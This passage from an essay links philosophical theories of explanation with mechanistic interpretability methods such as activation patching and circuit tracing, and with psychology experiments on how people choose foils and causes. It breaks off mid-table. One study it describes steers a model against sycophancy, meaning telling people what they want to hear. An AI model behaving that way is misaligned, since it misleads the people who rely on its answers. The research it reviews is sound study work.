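Harding and colleagues require an explanation to be causal as well as useful. They borrow Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. Someone who knew what the pills do, but not that he couldn't get pregnant anyway, would find his failure to get pregnant less surprising after learning that he takes them. But the pills don't explain why he didn't get pregnant, because they made no difference. This requirement lets Harding and colleagues avoid Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen, that on his account anything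 could explain anything.

This also gives Harding and colleagues a simple reading of Hanson's road accident, in which the physician blames a haemorrhage and the civic planner blames the shrubbery. Van Fraassen took the case to show that the relation between an explanation and what it explains varies with context. Harding and colleagues think the speakers are all citing parts of a single causal model, each suited to a different listener's decision. The speaker's profession is only a clue to who the listener is. If the physician had happened to see the crash, and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, talking about internal injuries would be no use.

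This concedes a lot to the plan for networks, because a leading pragmatic account now bases all the good answers on one body of causal facts. But the account also shows why taking extracts from that body is riskier than it sounds. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet his friends and finds that Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that matters too. When he asks Alice, she says, "because you were late". Taken literally, this tells him nothing new. It is still the best answer, because Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob can infer that it didn't.

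People draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. In a complete description of the lender's formula, a sentence about debt would not suggest that income is irrelevant, because the sentence about income would be there too. If the lender sends the applicant only the sentence about debt, she may well conclude that her income played no part. That conclusion would be false, even though the extract and the full description are both true. Whoever makes the extracts has to consider each time what the reader will infer from the omissions, and a better description of the network would not remove that need.

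Perhaps no example will settle the dispute between the ontic and pragmatic views. In *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, Railton (1989) came to think that people's intuitions about what explains what depend on their general picture of the world, so they are not neutral data for testing theories. He also suspected that the concept of explanation is too thin to resolve deep philosophical disagreements. The plan does not depend on who is right, because on either view someone has to choose what to tell Bob and needs to know about him to do it.

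### Definitions of mechanistic interpretability

Writers on neural networks have begun to take sides in this debate, and Williams and colleagues have called for philosophers to help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition under which an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
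| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the software around it | An account of a chatbot's answer that relies on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand |
| Ontic | The things it mentions are real | "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps | "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" |
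| Falsifiable | Evidence could show that it is wrong | A story that would fit anything the network did |

Nothing in the table mentions a listener. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that a network that has learned to generalise contains an "ur-explanation" for researchers to find, which is an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. In the fridge example, a program that picks out the higher reading and subtracts the lower one would ring the alarm on exactly the same occasions as the network, but it would be a wrong description of how the network does it.

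They argue that the ur-explanation is unique by adapting the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted what happens at every layer of a network but bore no relation to what the network computes. This is a decent reason to think that such an explanation captures something real, but a much weaker reason to think that it is the only one, because two explanations could describe the same activations in different terms and both predict them well. Researchers can test whether repeated analyses of a network even arrive at the same circuit.

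Ayonrinde and Jaburi sound much more like pragmatists about which explanation is best. They argue that this depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what they want to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a model's behaviour can manage with a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that you can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. They conclude that no general method could find explanations that are optimal for all purposes. Their view therefore combines a single target with many best explanations, which is close to Kohár's single mechanism and many explanatory texts.

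The model-level condition creates a separate difficulty for the plan. Kästner and Crook defend mechanistic interpretability as a way to reach a functional understanding of the whole system. But the products people use also include software that picks each token, runs searches, or passes messages between models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that explaining the network alone may not be enough to understand such systems. For example, an end user who asks why an assistant booked the wrong flight is asking about the system, and the reason may be an outdated web page that the network processed correctly.

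### What the weights settle

The argument for a single account begins with the claim that a complete description determines every output. This is true of neural networks, and the description already exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that for any input you can write down every calculation the network performs, and that this record is a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. They call it the straightforward explanation and say it is typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

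The fridge network has six weights (1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1) and a threshold of 2. Together with the network's layout, these numbers determine what the alarm will do in every case, but the nurse could study them without learning that the alarm responds to disagreement between the readings. Somebody has to notice that the two neurons' outputs always add up to the gap between the readings. This is easy with two neurons, but mechanistic interpretability exists to find such patterns among billions of weights. Researchers still have that work to do after training ends, even though the weights already determine every output.

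A similar gap appears when a question covers many cases at once. Railton discusses a gas in a closed container, on the old assumption that its molecules obey deterministic laws. The ideal text for the gas's present state would be a complete history of the molecules. Physicists usually say instead that almost any starting arrangement would have ended up near the same equilibrium. Railton counts this as information about the text, like learning that the First World War would have broken out even without the events in Sarajevo. A regulator who asks for the general logic of a system wants this kind of information. The weights determine it, but someone may have to work through an enormous number of hypothetical cases to extract it.

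Defenders of the plan can reply that they meant a description in terms of features and circuits, which people can read, rather than the raw weights. That reply is fair, but it gives up some of what made the weights attractive, since there is only one set of weights and writing it down requires no interpretation. A description in terms of features depends on choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers use to break activations into features. Using it assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. These assumptions may be sensible, but they do not follow from the weights, and other assumptions could produce a different description.

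Readers also have to understand the explanation. Railton defines explanatory information for a listener who knows all the concepts and terms in the ideal text and lacks only knowledge of what it contains. This fits one specialist talking to another, but the nurse or the loan applicant would need a translation as well as an extract, and a translator has to decide how to replace the unfamiliar terms.

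Specialists could face the same problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider whether a network might rely on alien concepts, which no human could understand however good the explanation. They conjecture that few if any such concepts matter to how networks behave, and leave the arguments for and against to future work. If they are wrong, parts of even the best description would be useless to everyone.

Even if all these problems were solved, some questions would remain because they are not about the network. Suppose an inspector asks why the alarm rings when the thermometers differ by more than 2 degrees rather than 3. The description includes the number 2 but not the reason for it. Perhaps each thermometer is accurate only to within one degree, so two good ones can differ by as much as 2. Railton's ideal text would include this reason because it traces the causes back beyond the fridge to the people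 who designed the alarm, whereas a mechanistic description covers only the network. Similarly, an applicant who wants to know why the lender chose 50 as the score for approval needs a record of that decision, such as meeting minutes, more than a circuit diagram.

She may also want to know whether the refusal was justified, and even Railton's infinite text would not be enough to answer that. Railton observes that people use the word "explanation" for diagnoses, excuses and apologies as well as for scientific arguments, but that well-informed people don't treat these as interchangeable. A complete history of the refusal would include every reason the lender had for its formula, but not a verdict on whether those reasons were good, which depends on standards of fairness and law. The mechanism can still matter to that verdict. If the law forbids lenders to use an applicant's postcode, a good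 description of a network might show that it had inferred the postcode from other data, and somebody would then have to decide whether that counts as using it.

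## Experiments on networks: how mechanistic methods choose a contrast

Lipton had trouble applying his Difference Condition to a single thermometer because there was no second one to compare it with. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem by running the same network again on a slightly different prompt. They choose a foil when they decide what the second prompt will be and which outputs to compare. Many published circuits are therefore answers to contrastive questions, even if nobody wrote those questions down.

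The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find this word by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left.

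Wang and colleagues argue that the network does much the same with a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", which raises its score as the next word.

### Patching one head

Researchers found such heads largely by patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the network:

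1. In the clean run, the network processes the original sentence, and the researchers store the activations of its heads.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a changed sentence. For example, they replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the changed sentence again, but they overwrite the activation of one head with the one they stored in the clean run.

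They then compare the runs by the logit difference, which here is score(Mary) − score(John). It is positive when the network favours "Mary" and negative when it favours "John". The numbers in this table are invented:

| Run | Score of "Mary" | Score of "John" | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.5 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 15.5 | −3.5 |
| Patched | 12.9 | 15.0 | −2.1 |

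To make heads comparable, researchers express the change as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2

Restoring this one head moved the network a fifth of the way back to its original preference, an effect of 0.2. An effect of 0 means that restoring the head made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the preference completely. Researchers repeat the test for each of the 144 heads and average each head's effect over hundreds of sentences.

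The logit difference in the invented clean run is close to the real average. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the network scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John".

This procedure fits the philosophers' theories well. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of every name. It helps to cause "Mary", but it would have helped to cause "John" just as much, so by Lewis's test it can't explain the contrast. The head also leaves the logit difference unchanged, which is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend that measure. Like the loan applicant's neighbour, the second prompt holds most things fixed, so only a few differences are left to explain the result.

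The procedure also has the limits of a contrastive answer, because the logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John". GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words. Explaining why the network wrote "Mary" rather than "the" or "his" requires a different experiment.

A head can also score well without raising the logit for "Mary". If the patched run had given "Mary" 12.0 and "John" 14.1, the logit difference would still have been −2.1 and the effect 0.2. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a patch can produce this result just by damaging the network, because damage tends to lower the logit of the leading answer, which in the corrupted run is "John". They advise looking at the two logits separately as well as at their difference.

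Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. This is a different test and can give a different result. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only if heads A and B both work. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run changes nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run ruins the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring A alone recovers the answer, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact.

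GPT-2 small has heads of the second type. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. A researcher who asked only whether "Mary" would still have had the higher logit without the name movers might have concluded that those heads were unimportant, although they normally do much of the copying.

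### The second prompt sets the question

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a network completes with "Rome", to show how much the result depends on the second prompt. If researchers patch from "The Louvre is in", they find the parts of the network that deal with the landmark, and if they patch from an Italian version, they find the parts that deal with the language. If they compare "in the city of" with "in the country of", they find the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the network recalls.

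They give a similar list for the indirect object task. The table adapts that list to the sentence about the drink, in which the names come in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the second prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
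| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one occurs twice |

A head that only tracks whether the answer was the first or the second name could matter in the first comparison but not in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for finding out what each part does and broad ones for checking that a proposed circuit is complete.

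Instead of using a second prompt, researchers sometimes set an activation to zero or to its average over many sentences, which changes the question again. Setting the activation to zero removes both the information that a name should come next and the information about which name. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, as in the last row of the table. These averages remove the information about which name but keep whatever the sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next.

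*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zeros for researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all. It recommends averages for those who take it for granted that the answer is a name and want to know how the network picks the right one. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who surveyed research on everyday explanation.) In van Fraassen's terms, the contrast class contains many kinds of words in the first case and only names in the second.

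They also tested the point on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the true circuit should be beyond dispute. One of these calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It needs the information that one of its connections carries about each character's position, but this information is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look useless, but replacing it with zeros makes the network fail.

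*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) counted that connection as part of the correct circuit and tested three automatic methods that work by swapping activations. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Joseph Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that is correct for swaps, all three got it exactly right. So even with complete knowledge of the program, the correct circuit depended on which comparison was specified.

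### How much the results change

Zhang and Nanda measured the effect of the second prompt on the indirect object task. In one experiment they changed the second "John" to "Mary". In another they left it alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the measure, they found these members of the known circuit:

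| Type of head | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | First two names become random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

(Negative name movers work against the right answer by lowering the score of the name they copy from. Induction heads help to detect the repeated name here.)

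Someone who had run only the second experiment might have dismissed the S-inhibition heads. That experiment's corrupted prompt doesn't contain the name "Mary", so a restored S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers but can't give them "Mary" to copy. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things about the same heads.

A third option is to blur the input with random noise instead of changing words, but this makes the question much less clear. A changed sentence has its own right answer, which can serve as the foil. Noise doesn't provide one, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the foil from the changed sentence. Noise also seems to disrupt the network in ways that ordinary sentences don't. When they swapped the names, the name movers switched cleanly to the other name, but under noise the name movers' attention was split almost evenly between the two. On a different task, completing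 a range of years such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17", noise and word changes picked out mostly different heads.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the circuit also changed with the amount of noise, which they varied from 0.01 to 5 on their scale. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. They describe changing the noise level as changing the experimental question, since the parts of a network that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

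But circuits can differ even when the question stays the same. Méloux and colleagues also kept the method fixed and redrew the sample of prompts 100 times. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap was only 0.56. The question was the same each time, so the disagreement is more like sampling error, and it would be a mistake to excuse it by saying that each circuit answers its own question.

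Joseph Miller and colleagues also found some sensitivity of this less interesting kind. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit alone preserves 87% of the network's logit difference. Other reasonable tests of the same circuit gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole network does, or below 0%, meaning that it favours "John". Some of these tests change the question, but others hardly change it. For example, the score rises substantially if you calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first.

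Evidence from other models is mixed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept one set of prompts fixed in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and varied only the contrast set. For toxic text, contrasts with matched prompts and with unrelated web pages produced two circuits with an overlap of just 0.07, yet steering the model with either circuit gave similar results. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the method found nothing useful when the contrasting text lacked the multiple-choice format of the sycophancy prompts.

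*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) provides some counter-evidence. It compared four ways of corrupting the input to protein models on the task of detecting repeated sequences. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism, and the circuits from one method lay largely inside those from the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied how common the input words were while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different parts carried out the same computation.

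These results make it hard to infer much from a low overlap alone. Two circuits may differ because the researchers used different foils, because they drew different samples, or because the network can do the same job with different parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers always ask how much of an interpretation depends on how they measured it. (How far circuit claims vary when analysts change several choices at once is the subject of *Explanation Multiplicity*.)

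### Choosing what to leave out

A foil narrows down the causes but can still leave many, because almost every part of a network has at least a tiny effect on the logit difference. Researchers therefore also have to decide how large an effect a part must have to be included in the circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda see this as a trade-off between size and performance. They consider a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%. The circuit of Wang and colleagues does well by this standard. Its heads matter only at certain positions in the sentence, so it includes only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

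However, Wang and colleagues measured the 87% with the network's MLPs still running. Disabling most of these MLPs one at a time did little harm, but disabling all those after the first layer together destroyed the network's ability to do the task. The circuit's success therefore depends on MLPs that the description leaves out.

A stricter test compares the circuit with the whole network after disabling the same heads in both. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should get worse by similar amounts. They usually did, but a search for combinations of heads that would make them diverge found cases where their logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, against an original logit difference of 3.56. A much simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the original behaviour about as well as the full circuit. A selected circuit can therefore match the network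 closely on ordinary sentences and still omit much of what the network would do if some of its heads were disabled.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict how the network would handle sentences unlike those they had built it from. Since the mechanism depends on spotting the repeated name, they guessed that repeating the right answer as well would confuse it, and inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day." The network then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John, the name that was already repeated, had no such effect. This is decent evidence that they had found a real part of the mechanism, although they acknowledge that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

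In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that handles selection differently. *Circuit Tracing* starts from one prompt and graphs the steps that led to the output. Because MLPs are hard to interpret, the researchers train a more readable substitute for them and trace the steps in the resulting "replacement model". According to the page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool based on this work, a graph contains features, the words of the input, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent the part of the original calculation that the substitute fails to reproduce.

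The full graph is usually too big to read, so researchers prune it. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post about a project that used these graphs, describes pruning by a threshold on the nodes' cumulative influence. Suppose seven nodes account for 40, 25, 15, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of the influence on an output. A threshold of 80 percent keeps only the first three.

With this sort of pruning, the researcher decides in advance how much of the influence within the graph to keep. That percentage is not the share of the original network's behaviour that the graph explains. If much of the influence passes through error nodes, a researcher can keep 80% of it and understand much less of the behaviour. To check a graph, researchers can change a feature's value and see whether the output responds as predicted.

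An attribution graph is also less contrastive than a patching result. It shows what contributed to the score of "Mary", which can include features that raise the score of every name. Explaining why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John" requires comparing the contributions to both scores.

A threshold on influence also doesn't account for whether a cause is abnormal or new to the listener, though people tend to choose causes on those grounds. If a network relies mostly on an applicant's income and slightly on a mistyped postcode, pruning may keep the income and drop the postcode, even though the applicant would probably most like to hear about the typing error.

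### Foils longer than a word

One objection to treating mechanistic interpretability as well suited to contrastive questions is that researchers choose foils for their own convenience. Few people outside research need to know why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Researchers like the question because both answers are single tokens, so they can read the two scores off the same run and subtract. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the ease of scoring a one-token answer as one reason for choosing this task. In *PatchLens*, which adapts patching for non-specialists, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note a similar restriction in a related technique, which works best when the next word is a single predictable token.

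Users' foils are rarely like this. A loan applicant's foil is an approval, and a user who asks why a chatbot refused to help is thinking of a whole answer that the chatbot never wrote. That answer could have been worded in thousands of ways, and the network would have produced it one token at a time, with a new calculation for each. A user's foil may even be a policy, as in "Why does it lecture me about my diet rather than just giving me recipes?" This question is about a pattern across many conversations, so no single pair of prompts can answer it.

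The objection has a partial answer. Patching does not require the foil to be one word, and researchers can sometimes find a word that stands in for something larger, such as "yes" or "no" in a loan decision. But then they need to show that the mechanism behind that word is also the mechanism behind the decision, and circuits often fail to transfer even between versions of one simple task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of such versions and found that the circuits transferred in both directions for only 43. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first item in a prompt scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

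The circuit can also depend on the prompt's wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the circuits for individual sentences vary with the template. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited. Méloux and colleagues found more agreement, with an overlap of about 0.80 between circuits for paraphrased prompts. But they averaged over whole sets of prompts, which would hide some of this variation, so a user who asks about one particular answer can't rely on that figure.

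Some research from 2026 goes further than a choice between two words. *CircuitSteer* contrasts sets of prompts, which is closer to a question about a policy, although its sycophancy test still used multiple-choice questions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies patching to a model's explanation of its own answer. The model reads a multiple-choice question and a cue that someone else has concluded the answer is, say, B. The researchers then ask the model why it chose B. In the comparison prompt, the cue names C, but the model is still asked to explain B.

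This one-letter change alters which option the cue names and also turns a cue that agrees with the answer into one that contradicts it. If patching from one prompt to the other alters the explanation, the experiment can't show which of the two differences was responsible. *What Would Falsify It?* acknowledges this and limits its claims accordingly. Changing only what the foil requires is harder with more complicated outputs.

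In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with a question a real user might ask. They studied an AI agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step it was supposed to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". The user would ask why it tried to type rather than click the link.

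For patching, the researchers needed pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, where the agent chose a valid action in one case and invented an action in the other. Real pairs differed in almost everything, including the website, the task and the history of earlier steps. The researchers tried to build pairs by deleting the valid action from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. Even when it did, the two runs soon differed too much to compare.

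They learned from patching that the list of actions has a strong influence, but not which property of the list misleads the agent. In this test, they measured the probability of the single word "Search". When they strengthened or weakened groups of heads and MLPs, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions.

Another method did much better at changing the behaviour. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated valid actions from invented ones. Pushing the activations along it corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The correction lost much of its effect when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. It might still be useful to an engineer, but it would not help the user with no Tesla understand why the agent hadn't clicked on "Shop".

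## Psychology experiments: how people choose a contrast and a cause

Researchers who patch a network choose the foil themselves, but people answering an ordinary why-question have to infer it from the situation. Psychologists had rarely studied how people do this before Besch and Gerstenberg tested 200 people.

### Guessing the foil

Their participants read very short stories. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Sally opens the window, and someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The asker could be wondering why Sally opened it instead of Frank, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. There were five scenarios in three versions each, making 15 stories, each with three candidate foils.

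One group of about 50 people chose the foil that they thought the asker had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size chose among the same alternatives, but each answered a different question:

| Question | Correlation with the foils people chose |
| --- | --- |
| What could happen next? (asked before Sally acts) | 0.58 |
| Which of these is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

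Answers to the last question were clearly the best predictor of which foil people chose. Expectations from before the event predicted individual choices worse than assuming all three foils were equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg think this is because people learn from the event itself. Before Sally acts, Frank is an obvious person to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, people may infer that she is hot too, or that she wants to do Frank a favour, and then the natural alternative is that she turns on the air conditioning.

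The gap between 0.82 and 0.58 may somewhat overstate the best question's advantage. That question shares the word "instead" with the foils it is supposed to predict, and people who were asked what could happen next were not allowed to answer that Sally opens the window. The answers to these two questions also correlated at 0.86, so they are hard to separate.

The researchers gave the same stories to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They put each question to each model 50 times and accepted only a single letter as the answer. Llama's most frequent foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral's in 6 and Qwen's in 5. Guessing would produce about as many matches as Mistral and Qwen had.

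The models' foils were also only weakly related to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. Such judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in people's foils, but 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama and much less for the two small models. The researchers predicted a model's individual choices less well from any of its other judgments than by treating the three foils as equally likely. They conclude that people who ask a chatbot why something happened may need to state the foil.

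A user probably cares more about whether the model finds the right foil than about whether its judgments are consistent, and 12 out of 15 is not terrible. The models also could not reason before answering, and newer ones may do better. But a model that always picked the most popular foil would still be wrong for everyone who had a different one in mind. In these stories, participants could assume that the asker knew exactly what they knew. A lender's system can't be built on that assumption, because a loan applicant may not know that human review exists.

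The system could ask her what she had expected. Or it could include the foil in its answer, as in "We refused you rather than sending you to a human because you owe 10 instead of 8", so that she can at least tell when it has answered the wrong question. Besch and Gerstenberg also suspect that people favour foils for which they have a good explanation. A company that has found a circuit for one convenient contrast would likewise be tempted to use that contrast in its explanations.

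### Choosing the cause

Even when the foil is clear, several causes may account for the difference. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's 2008 study is the best-known experiment on how people choose among them. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and she has repeatedly emailed reminders of this rule. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, although both had taken a pen.

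The professor's act is abnormal because it breaks a rule, but a cause can also be abnormal because it is rare. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which a professor gets new computers only if two committees approve. People who read that the budget committee almost never approves applications gave its approval more of the credit than did people who read that it almost always approves them.

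To measure this effect more exactly, Morris and colleagues invented a game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green one and a blue one. Participants rated how far they agreed that the green ball caused his win. The researchers varied the chance of each colour from 10% to 100% and collected almost 5,000 ratings from 999 people. Participants gave the green ball more credit when green was rare and when blue was common. When green was certain, its rating fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the other ratings. A ball that Joe was certain to draw is like the oxygen in the Challenger explosion, which was necessary but always present.

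The preference reversed when either colour was enough to win. In a second experiment with 1,013 people, the green ball got more credit when green was common. A theory by Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe predicts both results. It holds that people imagine the draw again. If they imagine no green ball, they ask whether Joe needed it. If they imagine a green ball, they ask whether it would generally be enough. When Joe needs both colours, this gives

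rating = chance of no green × 1 + chance of green × chance of blue

With a 70% chance of green and a 40% chance of blue, the theory predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. People's average rating was 0.47. When either colour is enough, the predicted rating is the chance of green. The theory's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.73 in the first game and 0.64 in the second, but it did not predict the sudden drop in ratings when green became certain.

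Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a different calculation, in which people imagine many ways the game could have gone. Each imagined draw copies the real one with probability *s* and is otherwise a fresh draw from the box. A cause seems important if it correlates strongly with the outcome across these imagined games. Suppose Alice wins by drawing a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green and a blue ball from a box where four in ten are blue. If *s* is 0.5, she gets green in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the imagined games and blue in 70%. Winning then correlates at about 0.72 with green and 0.52 with blue, so people should say that she won because of the green ball.

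This theory fitted the results of nine earlier studies well, including one in which people judged how far each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused his victory. The older theory also fitted much of that data, so Quillien and Lucas ran new experiments with more causes, and their theory fitted those results better. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces another model that did as well as the leading ones in a realistic situation where causes only sometimes produced their effects.

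Quillien and Lucas argue that someone could learn a complete causal model of a forest fire and still have no sense that the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. Both theories can rank the lightning above the oxygen only because they also use the probability of each cause. This matters for the idea of one complete mechanistic description, because a network's weights determine what it would do with any input but not how common each input is.

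In the loan example, the applicant would have been approved if she had earned 38 instead of 30, or if she had owed 4 instead of 10. Her low income and her high debt were therefore both needed for the refusal, like the green and blue balls. People will tend to blame the debt if most applicants earn about 30 but few owe as much as 10, and the income if large debts are common and low incomes are rare. The formula is the same in both cases, so whoever explains the refusal also needs to know about the other applicants.

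This selection can help listeners infer a rule as well as spare them effort. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the hidden rule of a game with urns. People who were told which draws others would pick as the causes got significantly closer to the rule than people who only saw the results or who got other information about which draws were relevant. This makes sense if listeners know the habits that Morris and colleagues measured. When a speaker credits the rare ball, both balls were probably necessary, and when the speaker credits the common one, either was probably enough.

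Some philosophers and psychologists read the pen story differently. *Two types of typicality* argues that when people say someone caused an outcome, they typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it". This is plausible for Professor Smith, who broke a rule, but it fits Joe's case less well, since nobody is to blame for drawing a green ball. Still, people may well use "cause" this way when a bank refuses them. If so, a list of the inputs that lowered their score would not tell them whom to hold responsible.

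### When people want more than one cause

Miller's survey found that people usually pick one or two causes. However, *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) points out that almost all experiments on causal selection have asked people to rate causes one at a time. The researchers also let people rate combinations. In their first game, a player needs coloured balls from at least two of three urns to win, and gets one from all three. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the urns were 5%, 50% and 95%. Most pairs of draws got higher ratings than single draws, and the highest-rated pair was the 50% and 95% urns. People had rated the 5% and 95% draws about equally on their own, so they can't have judged the pairs just by adding up the ratings of the single draws.

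But people do not always prefer an explanation with more causes. In a second game, a player needed two purple balls or two yellow ones to win, and drew two purple and one yellow. Of 311 participants, 260 gave the purple pair the highest possible score as the reason for the win. Adding the yellow ball, which did not contribute to the win, lowered the rating. People seem to have wanted all the causes that produced the win and no others.

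For losses, by contrast, participants preferred explanations that cited more causes than necessary. When the player drew four white balls and lost, two white balls, one from each colour's pair, would have been enough to lose. Participants rated explanations that cited three white balls at 7.37 on a nine-point scale, and those that cited two at 6.25. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people think of losing as failing at everything that could have helped. If the same is true of refusals, a rejected loan applicant may want a longer list of reasons than an approved one.

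Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked directly how complete an explanation seemed. Their participants played teachers marking students' explanations of invented things, such as why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete):

| Form of explanation | Average rating |
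| --- | --- |
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 |
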